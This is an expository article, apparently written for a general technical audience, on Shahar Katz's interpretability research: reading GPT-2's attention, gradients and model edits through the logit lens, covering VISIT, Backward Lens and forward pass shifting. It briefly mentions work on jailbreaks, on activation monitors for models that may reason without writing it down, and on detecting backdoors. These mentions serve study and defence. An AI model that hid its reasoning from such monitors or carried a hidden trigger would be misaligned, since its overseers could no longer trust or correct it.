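# Shahar Katz on interpreting language model gradients: the Backward Lens and related work

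## Shahar Katz and the reading of a model's internal vectors as words

Shahar Katz is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Katz studies language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These models take in a text and predict how it continues. Between the text and the prediction, a model works only with long lists of numbers. In several papers, Katz looks for ways to turn these numbers into something a person can read, and the methods in the first two turn them into words.

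Katz began publishing at the Technion in Israel, where Yonatan Belinkov also worked. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) drew GPT-2's computation as a graph whose nodes are labeled with words. A year later, in *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) similarly read gradients, the quantities that training uses to change a model, as words. It has become Katz's best-known paper. Its other two authors, Mor Geva and Lior Wolf, worked at Tel Aviv University. By December 2024 Katz was also listed there, alongside Wolf, on *Reversed Attention*, their study of attention gradients (Katz and Wolf, 2024).

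Wolf co-authored everything that followed. A paper on attention masking, also from December 2024, changes which parts of a prompt a model can draw on while it processes that prompt. Katz's page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists two 2025 preprints on less closely related topics, one on generating code line by line with guidance from running it and one on finding and pruning neurons that harm a model's performance. A third preprint from that year is about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Katz's ACL Anthology page lists three papers for 2026: TensorLens, which writes a whole model as a single linear operator; Self-Destruct, which plants weights that trigger a system error when the model starts producing harmful text; and ERASE, a method for removing chosen facts from a trained model.

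### How a transformer predicts a token

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector of d numbers, where d is 1,600 in the largest GPT-2. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

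After the final layer, the model normalises the last token's hidden state (a step written ln_f) and multiplies it by a decoding matrix D, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which are the model's prediction for the next token. The whole computation from prompt to prediction is called the forward pass.

Each layer, or transformer block, has two parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies every hidden state x by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

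q = xW_Q, k = xW_K, v = xW_V

The model multiplies the current token's query with an earlier token's key to get a raw score for that pair. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. The model does this in parallel on separate slices of the vectors, called attention heads. It then lays the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream.

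The second part is the MLP layer, which handles one token at a time and consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them:

MLP(x) = f(x·FF1)·FF2

This layer is easiest to picture as a set of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron has one vector in FF1 and another in FF2. The match between x and the FF1 vector determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the neuron adds its FF2 vector, scaled by that activation, to the output.

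Training adjusts all these matrices to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a known target token t. The loss is usually L = −log p[t], where p[t] is the probability the model gave the target. It is about 1.39 when that probability is 0.25 and about 0.11 when it is 0.9. A backward pass then works through the layers in reverse order to find how each weight affected the loss. For a layer that computed z = xW, it calculates the error vector δ = ∂L/∂z, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which Katz's papers call the Vector-Jacobian Product (VJP). At the model's final scores, the error vector's entry for the target is p[t] − 1, and its entry for any other token is that token's probability. Multiplying the error vector by a layer's transposed weights carries the error one layer further down.

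Once a layer has its input x and its error vector δ, the gradient of its weights follows as the product of the two:

∂L/∂W = xᵀδ

For a single token, the gradient for the weight matrix W has the same dimensions as W and is formed by multiplying every entry of the input by every entry of the error. For a prompt of several tokens, the gradient is the sum of these products, one per token. Training then moves W a small step against the gradient.

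### The logit lens

The method that Katz's first two papers rely on is older than both. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, pointed out that the decoding step at the top of GPT-2 also accepts vectors from further down. Any vector x of the right length will do:

LL(x) = softmax(ln_f(x)D)

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the most probable tokens serve as a reading of x. The logit lens gives a sequence of provisional predictions when applied to the hidden states of successive layers. When nostalgebraist ran it on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the middle layers continued "model with 175" with "million", which is plausible, but the text has "billion".

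The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would then produce gibberish. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream, which makes it easier to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer than to change them. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over one big one.

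Those reasons make the lens plausible near the top of the model, where the vectors are close to the form that D takes as input, but they give much less support for using it near the bottom. Nora Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the method fails to produce plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. One cause is what they call representational drift, in which a layer may encode a feature differently from the final layer. They address this by training a small translator for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) adds a reason to distrust even early readings that look like words. In early layers, most of the top-ranked tokens come from outside the thousand most frequent. Tens of thousands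 of tokens fall outside that thousand, so a readout with hardly any signal would consist mostly of them anyway.

Another weakness, at every layer, is that the lens shows which tokens a vector resembles, and resemblance is only a correlation. Later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, and information that the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. Nostalgebraist had already found an example in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word shows up in the lens only in the very last layers. The model must have carried it through the earlier layers in a form that the lens does not detect. To show that a vector causes a prediction, an experimenter has to change the vector and see whether the prediction changes.

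Newer readouts produce sentences, whereas the logit lens produces single tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an internal vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

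### VISIT: words inside the attention layer

By 2023 other researchers had used the logit lens on hidden states between layers and on MLP neurons. Katz and Belinkov applied it inside attention, particularly to the value vectors that a head retrieves from earlier tokens, which they call memory values. They used the plain lens because the trained translators work only on hidden states between layers and are designed to match the model's final output, while Katz and Belinkov wanted to see its intermediate predictions.

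Their measure is an overlap score. Take two vectors, apply the lens to both, keep the 50 highest-ranked tokens of each, and count how many tokens the two lists share:

I₅₀(x₁, x₂) = (number of shared tokens) / 50

A score of 0.3 means that two sets of 50 tokens have fifteen in common. Two sets drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary score about 0.001 on average. Two random vectors passed through the lens score higher, at 0.002, because the decoding has slight biases.

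Katz and Belinkov took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with their true answers and false replacements. Kevin Meng, Belinkov and two colleagues had built it in 2022 to test methods for editing the facts stored in a model. A typical prompt is "The capital of Norway is". GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, gets about 8% of the prompts right and often continues with a word like "the" instead. Katz and Belinkov therefore drew 100 prompts at random from those it answers correctly. The patterns held when they later repeated the analysis on unfiltered prompts, and parts of it on the larger GPT-2 XL.

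The raw output of an attention head was unreadable. Its top tokens did not overlap with those of the attention layer's output, the whole block's output, or the model's final prediction. When the head's output is multiplied by its share of W_O, the overlap appears and grows with depth, apart from a dip in the last layers. This is because a head works on a short slice of the vector, and the entries of that slice have no fixed relation to the entries of the residual stream until W_O maps one onto the other. Katz and Belinkov describe a head's output as a list of coefficients for how much of each W_O neuron to add. The output therefore needs to be multiplied by W_O before it is decoded.

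Katz and Belinkov ranked the heads of each layer by the norm (the length) of their output after W_O, and found that only the few heads with the longest outputs shared vocabulary with the layer's output. They describe attention as a gate that selects which heads' meanings enter the residual stream. The overlap in vocabulary is partly a result of arithmetic, since the longest vectors in a sum contribute most to its direction. The experiment also showed that the lengths are very uneven and that the dominant heads change from one prompt to another.

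The same pattern appears within individual heads. From about the fourth layer on, a head's top tokens overlap with those of the one to three memory values with the highest attention scores, and hardly at all with those of the rest. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two largest heads in one layer decode to "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and to "cities". The probability of "Tokyo" rises from below 1% at that layer's input to 25% at its output.

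Katz and Belinkov found almost no overlap between queries and keys, or between either of them and the values, even when they combined W_Q and W_K in the way that had worked for values and W_O. They leave two explanations open. A head may match on one subject and output another, in which case there is no overlap to find. Or queries and keys may occupy a separate space, because they only produce scores and never enter the residual stream. The lens would then not apply to them.

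### The flow graph

The tool VISIT draws a single forward pass as a graph. The nodes are vectors (hidden states, heads, memory values and individual neurons), and the edges are the operations that connect them. Even for the smallest GPT-2, the full graph has many thousands of nodes, too many to look at, so most of the design is about what to leave out.

The tool gives every edge a score. When the model multiplies a vector by a coefficient, such as an attention score or a neuron's activation, the score is that coefficient. When the model adds one vector to another, the score is the norm of the added vector. At each step the tool keeps the highest-scoring edges and drops any node left without one. It keeps all the heads, but only the memory values with the highest attention scores and the most active neurons of W_O and the MLP. Each remaining node is labelled with its top token under the logit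 lens. The node's colour shows how highly the model's final answer ranks in that projection, and an edge's width shows its score.

A user reads the graph by working backwards from a change in the prediction. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Buenos Aires is the capital of" with "Argentina". The probability of "Argentina" rises from under 1% to about 63% across the block at index 8. The widest edge into the attention output comes from head 11, whose top token is "Argentina". In that head, the memory value with the highest attention score comes from the input token "Aires". This analysis takes a few minutes on a laptop.

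### What the graph turned up

Katz and Belinkov first tried the tool on a case with a known answer. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had altered parts of the model and measured the effect to find which heads are responsible. Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output, and Negative Name Mover Heads make it less likely. The flow graph for the same prompt shows both kinds. Name Mover Heads have "Mary" among their top tokens, while a negative head in layer 10 ranks "Mary" last in the vocabulary. The graph also shows that this negative head gets its content from the memory value of the input token "Mary".

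This agreement is the best evidence in the paper that the readings track what components do, because the earlier result came from interventions. But it was shown on only one prompt, and the authors knew what they were looking for. The same graph also shows that reading components one at a time can mislead. The attention output of layer 10 decodes to "John", with "Mary" at around 2%, but after the model adds that output to the residual stream, the sum decodes to "Mary" at almost 93%.

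The second finding concerns layer norm, a step that rescales a vector before each part of a block and then applies a set of learned weights. Engineers include it for numerical stability, but when Katz and Belinkov decoded vectors before and after it, they found that function words consistently lost probability and content words gained it. They therefore describe layer norm as a semantic filter. At layer 15, the top ten tokens before the step include "the", "not" and "a". After it, all three are gone, and the list includes "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond". The effect is weaker at layer 13, where "not" and "the" drop down the list but stay in the top ten. The lens itself begins with a normalisation, which cancels any plain rescaling, so the shift must come from the learned weights.

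The third finding came from browsing, when Katz and Belinkov noticed that some neurons in FF2 seemed to be active on every prompt. A count showed that in each of the layers 18 to 23, at least one neuron is among the 100 most active of 4,096 more than 85% of the time. If activity were spread evenly, the figure would be about 2.4%. These neurons have unusually long vectors that decode to a nearly flat distribution over tokens, with function words at the top for at least one neuron per layer. A few of their weights are extremely large, which connects them to "rogue dimensions", the handful of coordinates that earlier researchers had found dominating the hidden states of language models. Katz and Belinkov named them regularization neurons and suggest that they act as a constant that the model adds regardless of the subject. Nobody switched the neurons off to test this, and all 100 prompts are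 factual statements that break off just before the answer, which is a narrow sample for calling a neuron always active.

Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that the whole paper lacks causal tests. They also concede that the pruning assumes the most active neurons decide the prediction, and that a graph without the less active ones "might give misleading conclusions". The overlap score counts only identical tokens, so two lists of synonyms score zero.

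Later tools have begun to add the missing interventions. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar flow diagram with a function that replaces part of a hidden state with the embedding of a token the user picks. When Mistral, a newer model, swapped two digits while reversing a number, injecting an "8" at the right spot corrected the order, but the model then added an extra digit at the end.

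## Reading gradients as words: the Backward Lens

VISIT follows a trained model as it makes a prediction, but doesn't show how the model learned the facts it uses. The model learns those facts during training, through gradients. In *Backward Lens*, Katz and colleagues applied the logit lens to gradients, and as far as they could tell, they were the first to do this with a language model. The paper won a Best Paper Award at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

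The paper studies a single backward pass on one prompt. GPT-2 medium completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona". Running a backward pass with a different target, such as "Paris", gives a gradient for every weight matrix in the model. Katz and colleagues look only at the MLP layers, because earlier work suggested that models store most of their factual knowledge there.

Every neuron in FF2 has a vector, and the gradient contains a matching vector that gives the direction of change. The logit lens can decode these gradient vectors one neuron at a time, but doing so for a single edit to GPT-2 medium would produce almost 200,000 lists of words, because the model has 24 layers, each with two MLP matrices of 4,096 neurons.

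### Why a handful of vectors is enough

For a single token, the gradient is xᵀδ. Take a tiny layer with x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1, 0). The gradient is then

3  −1  0
6  −2  0

Both rows are multiples of δ, and all the columns are multiples of x, so the matrix has rank 1, meaning its rows contain only one independent direction. This is true for a layer of any size.

A prompt of n tokens gives a sum of n such products:

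∂L/∂W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ

Each product has rank 1 (or 0, if one of its vectors is zero), so the sum has rank at most n. Researchers working on model editing and more efficient fine-tuning had already noticed that these gradients have low rank. Katz and colleagues extended the observation to a sequence of tokens and used it to predict the rank.

GPT-2 splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into the six tokens "L", "ion", "el", "Messi", "plays" and "for". Each MLP gradient in GPT-2 medium has about 4.2 million entries, but it can be rebuilt exactly from six inputs and six error vectors, one of each per token, which total 30,720 numbers.

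The last MLP layer is a special case because its gradient has rank 1. The loss depends only on the prediction at the final token, and other tokens can affect that prediction only through attention. In the last block, attention comes before the MLP layer, so the MLP layer's output for an earlier token such as "Messi" cannot affect the prediction. The error vector for that token is therefore zero, and only the final token contributes to the gradient.

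Katz and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 prompts from CounterFact, with several sizes of GPT-2 and with Meta's Llama2-7B. In the last layer, the rank was 1. In the other layers, it equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time. It was occasionally one or two lower, which means some of the vectors were linearly dependent.

The saving depends on the text being short. Ordinary training computes a loss at every position and on many texts at once. With a loss at every position, even the last layer's gradient would usually have a rank above 1. Once a batch has more than 1,024 tokens, the bound adds no information for GPT-2 medium, because the shorter side of its MLP matrices already limits the gradient's rank to 1,024. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient entry by entry, which changes its rank. Katz and colleagues avoided these complications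 by using plain gradient descent on one prompt at a time.

### Which vectors the lens can read

The logit lens accepts only vectors of length d, the size of a hidden state. FF1 takes a vector of length d and returns one that is usually four times as long, so its inputs fit the lens and its error vectors do not. FF2 maps back to length d, so there it is the error vectors that fit. Katz and colleagues therefore write the gradient of neuron j in two ways:

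FF1: δ₁[j]·x₁ + … + δₙ[j]·xₙ
FF2: x₁[j]·δ₁ + … + xₙ[j]·δₙ

Katz and his coauthors call the vectors in these sums spanning sets. The bracketed terms are numbers that determine how much of each vector a neuron receives. In FF2, xᵢ[j] is the activation of neuron j on token i, so the most active neurons get the largest changes.

Reading FF1's gradient therefore means decoding inputs from the forward pass, which others had done before. The error vectors of FF2 were new material.

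To check that the short route matches the long one, Katz and colleagues decoded all 4,096 neurons of both gradients in layer 14 for the Messi edit. In FF2, the longest neuron gradients were nearly identical to the error vector of the last token, "for", except sometimes in sign. The shortest, with lengths around 0.001, decoded to the same tokens as a vector of zeros. In FF1, one of the longest decoded to "Football", "Jr" and "Team", which looks like a blend of the inputs at "plays", "Messi" and "for".

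### What the first error vector contains

It isn't obvious that an error vector, which is a derivative of the loss, should decode to anything sensible. There is some reason to expect words in hidden states, because the model turns them into a prediction. The argument that error vectors also contain words starts at the top of the model, with the decoding matrix D. Column k of D is eₖ, the embedding of token k.

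Multiplying the error at the model's final scores (p[t] − 1 for the target, p[k] for any other token) by the transpose of D gives a vector of length d:

v = p[1]e₁ + p[2]e₂ + … − eₜ

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so v is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the embedding of the target token.

Suppose the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.7, "Madrid" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1, and the target is "Paris". The weights in v are then +0.7 for "Barcelona", +0.2 for "Madrid" and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for "Paris".

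The lens scores each token by taking the dot product of v and that token's embedding. It normalises v first, but this example leaves that step out. If all embeddings had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, "Barcelona" would score 0.7, "Madrid" 0.2, "Paris" −0.9, and each of the other 50,000 or so tokens 0. Softmax keeps this order, so "Paris" is the least probable token. A token whose embedding resembles that of "Paris", and none of the others, also gets a negative score. For example, if "France" had a similarity of 0.5 to "Paris", it would score −0.45.

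Training subtracts the gradient, so the update adds the tokens at the bottom of the ranking to FF2 and removes those at the top. Katz and colleagues therefore read the rankings for FF2's error vectors from the bottom.

Real embeddings are not all perpendicular, because GPT-2 has many more of them than a hidden state has dimensions. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), which analyzes decoding matrices, points out that the rank of the matrix limits the number of independent directions for choosing tokens. So the formula for v is exact if we ignore layer norm, but "Paris" is only expected to be at the very bottom. Katz and colleagues think that the similarity between related tokens should strengthen the effect.

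The formula also predicts that the target will stand out more than the model's original answer. The weights add up to zero, so the target's negative weight is as large as the positive weight of all the other tokens combined. The original answer gets only a share of that positive weight, which can be small when the model was unsure. In the experiments, the target ranked near the bottom in most layers of GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 xl and Llama2-7B. The original answer ranked fairly high in the later layers, but not at the top.

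*Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* (Mircea et al., 2024) used a similar split for a different purpose, separating gradients into a part that raises the score of the correct token and a part that lowers the scores of the others. During training the two parts can come to oppose each other, until improving the loss along one makes it worse along the other. This complete opposition reliably appeared when smaller language models stopped improving.

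The vector v described above reaches the lower layers from the top of the model through the residual stream. At each layer, the backward pass carries v down unchanged and adds the error that comes back through the layer itself. The last token's error vector in every MLP layer therefore contains v plus the corrections accumulated on the way down. The other tokens get no direct copy of v, because their error arrives only through attention.

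### From Barcelona to Paris

The table below shows the lens's output for the Messi edit in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium. The third column lists the lowest-ranked tokens for FF2's error vectors, and the fourth lists the highest-ranked tokens for FF1's inputs.

| Prompt token | Length of FF2 error vector | Least probable tokens (FF2 error vector) | Most probable tokens (FF1 input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne | comma, the |
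| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É | fall, fish, wood |
| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France | Cruz, McC, Esp |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain | Jr, Junior, Sr |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit | football, golf, alongside |
| for | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen | Team, team, a |

"Paris" appears twice in some rows because GPT-2 has separate tokens for the word with and without a space before it. The inputs to FF1 are what the model had computed by layer 14 of the forward pass, such as the prediction that a team should follow "for", so they have nothing to do with Paris.

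The error vectors mostly fit the theory, with one exception. The two longest in this layer are at "Messi" and "for", but only the one at "for" decodes to the target. The one at "Messi" decodes to fragments of words, so the lens doesn't explain it.

Llama2-7B shows both sides of the edit more clearly. At "for", "Barcelona" ranks at the top of the error vector through much of the upper half of the model. In the last few layers, "Argentina", Llama's second guess, is also among the top tokens. "Paris" is second from the bottom, with only an empty token below it. This closely matches the worked example, with positive weights on the model's own guesses and a large negative weight on the target. At "i", the last piece of "Messi" in Llama's vocabulary, "France" is among the lowest tokens in several layers.

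Other edits follow the pattern less closely. When Katz and colleagues changed the completion of "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC" in Llama2, "Apple" was often at the top of the last token's error vectors, but "BBC" was only third from the bottom. Changing the completion of "Pikachu is a type of" to "music" in GPT-2 xl put "music" at the bottom of the last token's error vector in most layers. The top word was "Pokémon" in the highest layers and "mammals" in lower ones, and both were apparently among the model's candidate answers.

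### Where the updates are largest

A word in an error vector matters little if the vector is close to zero, because then it barely changes any weights. To find where the changes happen, Katz and colleagues divided the CounterFact prompts into segments, such as the subject and the last token, and averaged the length of the error vectors in each segment and layer of GPT-2 xl. The lengths are close to zero almost everywhere outside two regions. One is at the subject's tokens in the early layers, especially the last subject token. The other is at the last token of the prompt, around the second quarter of the model's 48 layers (described in the paper's appendix as "around the middle").

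In an edit that changes the maker of the iPod Nano from Apple to BMW, for instance, the largest updates fall on "Pod". Katz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that changes at the last subject token alter the information that attention later carries from the subject to the end of the prompt.

The size of a token's contribution to the gradient is the length of its error vector times the length of its input. Katz and colleagues plotted the inputs too and found no correlation between the two lengths, so a map of error vectors alone could misjudge how much some tokens contribute.

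In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients on hidden states during 100 edits of GPT-2 xl and Qwen2.5 7B. They used a different kind of edit, which optimises a single vector inserted in a lower-middle layer at the last subject token, and measured the gradients in the layers above it. They also found two peaks, at the last subject token and at the last token of the relation (the "of" in "is a citizen of"). The two studies agree only roughly on the subject peak, since Katz and colleagues found it in the early layers and Liu and colleagues did not look below the edited layer.

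Liu and colleagues then restored individual MLP outputs in a run with a corrupted prompt to test which of the two places the edited model depends on. After the edit, the subject's influence had grown far more than the relation's. So a large gradient at a token shows that changing the model there would reduce the loss, but not that the finished edit will rely on that token.

### Where the reading breaks down

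Many cells in the paper's charts contain strange tokens such as "VIDIA" because the vectors being decoded have almost no length. Decoding a vector of zeros ranks a comma, "the" and "and" highest and "VIDIA", "advertisement" and "Companies" lowest, and very short vectors give nearly the same lists.

The lens begins with a layer norm, which brings most vectors to the same scale but leaves very short ones small. This happens because layer norm adds a small constant before it divides, to avoid dividing by zero, and the constant keeps very short vectors from being fully scaled up. In GPT-2 medium, a vector of length 0.001 comes out at about 1% of the normal size, so the lens's output reflects little except the fixed bias that layer norm adds to every vector.

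Katz and colleagues address this by rescaling each vector before decoding it, a method they call the normalised logit lens. In the Pikachu example, "music" then appears at several more tokens, including "is" and "a", where the plain lens had shown mostly non-English characters. But rescaling also makes a vector with almost no effect on the weights look as readable as one with a large effect, so they colour each cell in their charts according to the vector's original length.

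Rescaling does not help much in the early layers, and the lowest layers in the Pikachu chart still decode to fragments like "tick" and "lean". The lens also decodes ordinary hidden states poorly in these layers. Katz and colleagues leave open whether gradients use the same coordinates in every layer or need to be translated in the lower ones. This is a serious gap because one of the two regions with the largest updates is in those early layers.

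The derivation also leaves out layer norm, dropout, biases and positional embeddings. In the backward pass, a layer norm multiplies each entry of the error by a learned weight and removes the part that points along the hidden state. Near the top of the model, the hidden state points partly toward the predicted token, so this could remove some of "Barcelona" from the error vector. But the experiments used models with their layer norms in place, and the target still ranked near the bottom in most layers, so the simplification seems to do little harm to the main prediction.

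The Jacobian lens, a newer method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, may help with the early layers. It uses backpropagation to measure how a small change to a hidden state at one layer shifts the final layer. Averaging the result over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J for each layer, and the lens decodes Jh where the logit lens decodes h. The two lenses are the same if J is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues report readable content in layers where the logit lens produces none, though roughly the first third of the model remains noisy. J could in principle be applied to FF2's error vectors too, since an update adds these to the layer's output with the sign reversed. This might make some, but not all, of the early-layer gradients readable.

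*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses lenses of this kind to read what fine-tuning has changed in a model and detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates. This is closer to practical use than reading a single gradient step on one prompt. However, the Jacobian lens takes more compute to set up. Fitting it takes one forward pass and as many backward passes as the hidden state has entries for each prompt used, although it only has to be fitted once per model.

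Other later papers mention the Backward Lens without using it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) cites it among the work that extended the logit lens beyond hidden states, and follows that work in treating a lens reading as a faithful explanation of what an internal feature does. The gradient result gives weak support for this. Katz and colleagues can defend their readings near the top of the model because the backward pass puts token embeddings into the error vectors, but an arbitrary internal feature isn't guaranteed to contain token embeddings.

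## Imprint and shift: how a gradient step changes what a model says

A gradient changes a model only when training subtracts it from the weights. Katz and colleagues calculate algebraically what an MLP layer would output if it were updated and run again on the same input. In their notation, the update adds the gradient multiplied by a negative learning rate, η, to the weights.

In FF1, the gradient for neuron j is a copy of the input x, multiplied by that neuron's error δ[j]. After the update, the neuron's match with x is

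x·(FF1[j] + ηδ[j]x) = x·FF1[j] + η‖x‖²δ[j]

The first term is the old value. In the second, ‖x‖² is the squared length of the input, which is 5 for the input (1, 2). If η is −0.1 and δ[j] is −0.4, the value rises by 0.2. A negative δ[j] means that a higher value would lower the loss, so this change is in the right direction. The neuron then usually fires more strongly, but not always, because GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, rises with its input only above about −0.75. Katz and his coauthors call this half of the process the imprint, because FF1 now contains copies of an input the layer has just received.

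In FF2, neuron j receives a copy of the error vector δ, multiplied by the neuron's own activation a[j]. Its contribution to the output becomes

a[j]·(FF2[j] + ηa[j]δ) = a[j]·FF2[j] + ηa[j]²δ

Summed over all the neurons, the update moves the layer's output by η‖a‖²δ, which is the "shift" in "imprint and shift". Each neuron's activation is squared, so every neuron moves the output in the same direction, even one with a negative activation. In the earlier example, δ had weights of +0.7 on "Barcelona", +0.2 on "Madrid" and −0.9 on "Paris". With η = −0.1 and ‖a‖² = 4, the output gains 0.36 of the embedding of "Paris" and loses 0.28 of "Barcelona" and 0.08 of "Madrid".

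This algebra applies to any linear layer, including those outside language models. A step on one input moves the layer's output along −δ, so FF1 also shifts its output, and FF2 also stores copies of its input. The names "imprint" and "shift" refer to the vectors that the logit lens can read. The experimental finding that FF2's error vectors contain the target's embedding is specific to language models.

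The proof treats one token at a time. In a longer prompt, the update also contains copies of the other tokens' inputs, which change the result for x whenever they overlap with x. The second half of the proof assumes that only FF2 changes. In ordinary training, FF1 changes in the same step, so the activations differ on the second run, and changes in the layers below alter the input too. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam.

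Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their account is based on single edits with fixed embeddings. Fine-tuning usually takes many steps on many prompts, and training from scratch also learns the embeddings. At the start of pretraining the embeddings are random, so moving an output toward one of them can't yet mean much. Imprint and shift therefore describes one edit to a trained model and doesn't explain how pretraining stored the model's facts.

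### Editing without a backward pass

If the shift does most of the work in an edit, it should be possible to make the edit without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 xl with a method they call forward pass shifting:

1. Choose one of the model's 48 MLP layers. They used layer 35.
2. Run the model once on the prompt and record a, the last token's input to FF2.
3. Look up e, the target's embedding, in the decoding matrix. If the target consists of several tokens, take the first.
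4. Add ηaᵀe to FF2, this time with a positive η (0.24).

On the same prompt, the layer's output now moves by η‖a‖²e, directly toward the target. This is a crude approximation of the real gradient. It ignores every token except the last, the push away from the old answer, the corrections to the error vector as it passes backward through the layers, and all of FF1. The closest earlier method Katz and colleagues know of is from 2022. Damai Dai and colleagues found the neurons active for a given fact in a different type of language model and injected the new answer's embedding into them.

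The test used 1,000 edits from CounterFact, each made on a fresh copy of the model. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the target becomes the model's top answer to the edited prompt, and paraphrase is the same percentage for reworded prompts. Neighbourhood is the accuracy on similar prompts whose answers should not change. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, here sentences from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

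| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shifting | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |
| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| Fine-tuning layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |

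ROME, MEMIT and MEND were built for editing. ROME and MEMIT compute a new output for the subject of the fact and solve for weights that produce it, and MEND trains small networks that turn gradients into edits. Forward pass shifting matches ROME on the edited prompt itself, and the paper bases its claim to be on par with the best methods on this result. It trails ROME by 30 points on paraphrases. It barely affects perplexity, whereas ROME's average perplexity is much worse. A few disastrous edits probably account for that average, since the standard deviation is 786.

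Comparing forward pass shifting with fine-tuning the same layer is more informative. The two methods score within five points of each other on the first three measures, while fine-tuning layer 0 gives a very different pattern. We would expect this if forward pass shifting captures most of what gradient descent does at layer 35, but the evidence is indirect, because two different weight changes can produce similar scores. Katz and colleagues also picked the layer and learning rate that did best on this same benchmark, which probably raises the method's scores a little.

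### Why the edit spills over

The unedited model answers only 11.2% of the neighbourhood prompts correctly. The edit lowers this to 6.0%, a loss of nearly half its correct answers.

The same algebra shows how this can happen. If another prompt produces activations b at layer 35, the edit moves the layer's output for that prompt by η(a·b)e, where a·b measures how much the two sets of activations overlap. If they don't overlap, the output doesn't change. But a prompt about another footballer that also ends in "plays for" probably activates many of the same neurons, so the edit pushes its answer toward "Paris" as well. Katz and colleagues suggest that shared activations are the cause, but they don't test this. The overlap would also help the edit carry over to paraphrases, so an edit of this kind can't easily improve one score without hurting the other.

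They also warn about the benchmark as a whole, because a high efficacy score may reflect "output shifting" rather than editing. Getting the desired answer to one prompt is little evidence of how the model's answers to similar prompts have changed. They therefore present forward pass shifting as a case study and do not recommend it over existing methods.

Later work on other kinds of weight change gives reason to take the warning seriously. The edits that Liu and colleagues studied relied too heavily on the subject, which suggests that a model can reach a correct answer through a distorted process. A similar problem affects unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, describes hundreds of small experiments run over eight months. Almost all the methods made the model bad at predicting the material it was supposed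 to forget, but a little further training usually brought the knowledge back almost at once. The report concludes that the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Giving a new answer is different from losing an old one, but in both cases the output can change a great deal while much of what produced the old output stays in the weights.

### ERASE: removing facts selectively

In 2026, Katz returned to the problem of side effects, publishing an unlearning method called ERASE with Itzik Waizman and Lior Wolf. Like earlier methods, ERASE uses gradient steps, but it changes them in three ways to protect the rest of the model.

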